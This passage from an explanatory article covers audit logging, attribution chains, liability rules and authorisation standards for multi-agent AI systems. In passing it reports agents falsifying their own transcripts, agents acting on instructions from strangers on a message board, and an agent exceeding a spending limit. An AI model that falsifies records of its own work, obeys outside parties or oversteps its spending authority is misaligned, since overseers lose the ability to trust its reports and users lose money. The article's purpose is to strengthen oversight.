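Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record contains the whole chain, from the program that acted back to the person who made the request. Relevant actions are those that a company's rules might cover, such as payments, database queries and approvals. If a system takes 100 such actions and an auditor can recover the full chain for 60 of them, attribution completeness is 0.6.

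Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the auditor can recover. Suppose each of the 100 chains has four links: payment service, buying agent, orchestrator and user. Sixty records identify all four. If the other 40 identify only the payment service, the depth is (60 × 4 + 40 × 1)/100 = 2.8. If they are missing only the user, it is (60 × 4 + 40 × 3)/100 = 3.6. Completeness is 0.6 in both cases, but the second set of records would be far more useful after an accident.

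To calculate either number, the auditor has to know the full chains. In a test, the auditor knows them from setting them up, but after a real incident the missing links may be unknown. The measures are therefore better suited to checking a system before deployment than to judging the evidence after an incident.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a fact the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains. If the shopping assistant's log left out the $150 limit, for example, an auditor would see a $180 payment under a $200 mandate and could not tell that anything was wrong.

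As evidence that better records are practical, the paper reports results from Aegis, a program made by some of the same researchers. Aegis checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it. It supports 14 agent frameworks, and in tests it blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it records the immediate actor more reliably than the chain behind that actor, so it only partly solves the problem that attribution completeness measures.

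### Who checks whom, and where liability stops

Even a complete chain doesn't settle who should pay when something goes wrong. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose rules for this. The paper describes a design for large markets in which agents hire one another.

Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. A has a contract with B but not with C. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B, and B can then claim from C. B can't avoid A's claim by blaming C. American law has a similar rule for subagents, such as a rent collector hired by a property manager.

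The duty to check works the same way. B must verify C's work and obtain signed proof. When B delivers the finished job, A checks B's own work, then checks the signed proof to confirm that B properly verified C's. A doesn't have to inspect C directly, but it must trust B's ability to inspect, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent body certify B's checking process.

B may have a reason to check badly, because it gets paid when A accepts the job. Under the paper's proposal, B puts a deposit into escrow before starting, and A can challenge the result within a set period by putting up a matching amount. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. This might suit an expensive engineering job, but few people would go through it over a $180 pair of shoes. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the full procedure would not be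 worthwhile for small, predictable tasks.

They would also prevent some disputes by delegating only work that somebody can check. If a task is too vague or too hard to verify, the orchestrator should keep dividing it until each part has a clear test. A price limit is easy to test, but "choose shoes I will like" would still need the user's opinion.

In a long chain, a user might have to wait while each company sought compensation from the next. The paper therefore proposes "liability firebreaks", points in the chain that contracts would set in advance. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the user for new authority.

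In practice, the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability. Suppose the $180 payment went through by mistake and the buying agent belonged to another firm. With a firebreak at the orchestrator, the user could claim from the shopping assistant's provider without finding out who built the buying agent. The best place for a firebreak is probably the point where work leaves the last company the user has a contract with. Beyond that point, the user has no say in which agents are used and may never learn which ones were involved.

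### What companies can use today

Token exchange has the clearest record of use. The standard came out in January 2020, and Mike Jones wrote in *The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange specification is now RFC 8693* that Box, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and many others were already using the approach. That was before companies sold today's kind of AI agents, so it doesn't show how many companies now record a full chain of agents.

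Engineers are trying to fill the gaps in the standard. It permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain over several exchanges, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They work for companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, and propose six sets of rules. One discloses the whole chain, while others disclose part of it or only the current actor. An April draft on the same subject, hosted by the IETF (2026), would also make the nested entries count in some cases instead of serving only as history. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to describe agents that act for people across several organisations.

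These are proposals by individuals that the IETF has not approved as standards. Such drafts expire after about six months unless someone renews them. The first version of McGuinness's draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and the draft by Prasad and colleagues is due to expire on 17 December.

AP2 is further along, with a published specification and sample programs that developers can run. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords, has taken over standardising it. Shops can already use an extension to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online sales, to declare that they accept AP2 mandates. PayPal says its systems are positioned to make mandates work on a large scale, but this is a statement of intent and doesn't show that customers are paying this way.

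The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about identifying and authorising AI agents. The paper is an early step and places no duties on anyone.

SARC, the DeepMind design and a prototype from the University of Florence all remain research proposals. Becattini, Verdecchia and Vicario describe the Florence prototype in *An Accountability-Based Architectural Tactic for Agent Cooperation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. The prototype records which agent assigned a job, which agent is responsible for it and what that agent has to achieve, such as testing at least 85% of its code. This record is useful because an agent can be permitted to do a job without being responsible for it. In the sepsis experiments, every coder could have tested the whole program, but an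 ordinary team gave nobody that job.

### Permission is not causation

A record of permissions shows who was allowed to act but may reveal little about who caused the result. The record of the $180 attempt shows that the buying agent exceeded its limit. The agent might have ignored the limit or misread the price, or the orchestrator might have left the limit out of its message. A different company could be at fault in each case. An investigator would still have to read the messages, perhaps with the help of failure-attribution methods, though these often identify the wrong agent. Nian and colleagues say tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved.

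In the case of the misdirected refunds, the orchestrator had permission to request refunds and the refund agent had permission to pay them. With good logging, all 300 payments could have had a complete chain, for an attribution completeness of 1, and the money would still have gone to the wrong people. But an investigator could have found the fault much faster by using the records to see which agent supplied each customer number.

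Separate chains can also exceed a spending limit together. Suppose the orchestrator asks three buying agents to look for shoes, gives each a limit of $150, and each buys a pair at that price. Every chain obeys the intersection rule, but the agents have spent $450 in total when the allowance was $200. AP2's budget condition partly addresses this by adding up all the payments under one reusable mandate, but it works only if the agents share that mandate and somebody keeps the running total.

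A delegation record would have captured even less of the July attack, because many of the agents took instructions from strangers on a message board. For such cases, Nian and colleagues suggest recording a network of influence that shows which agent's output affected which other agent's actions. They define this network but do not show how to record it. Recording it would be difficult, because one agent can influence another through any file that both can read.

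### Keeping the record honest

All these proposals depend on records that the agents can't change. Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can edit the log unnoticed. At the next, programs can add entries but can't delete or reorder them. At the third, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. At the highest, entries carry digital signatures that an outsider can verify.

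OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts in July, so the lower levels are inadequate for agents with an incentive to cheat. But if the buying agent describes its own payment and another program signs the description, the entry can still be false, because the signature only makes later changes detectable. The payment service should write that entry instead, since it receives the payment request. Signing a log after an accident also doesn't help much, because the signature can't show whether anyone altered the log before it was signed.

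Anita Srinivasan's proposal to make handoff logs compulsory would have to specify who writes and keeps them. Otherwise a company could comply by letting its agents write their own logs.

Keeping such records need not slow a system much. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, so a job with 1,000 calls would take about eight seconds longer, while a language model often needs several seconds for a single reply. The larger burdens are probably storing the records, managing the signing keys and getting different companies' systems to work together.

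Detailed records make privacy harder to protect. A log that lets an investigator reconstruct a purchase also reveals what the customer bought, from whom and for how much. AP2 limits this exposure by giving the merchant the list of items and showing payment companies mainly the amount and the payee. In a dispute, someone has to combine the two sets of records, and AP2 leaves others to decide how long to keep them and how to retrieve them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not reconciled full records with laws that require companies to collect as little personal data as possible.

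Tomašev and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an agent prove it had stayed under $150 without revealing what it bought. These proofs take extra computing and time. They warn that safety could become "a luxury good" if only wealthier users can afford strong checks, and that agents competing on price will have a reason to skip them. They therefore call for a minimum level of reliability for everyone and compulsory checks on some kinds of task, including financial transactions.

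To meet that minimum for a pair of shoes, the payment service might only need to check the lowest spending limit in the chain, refuse anything above it and keep a short signed record of the refusal. Proofs from every agent in the chain make more sense for work that is expensive or impossible to undo.
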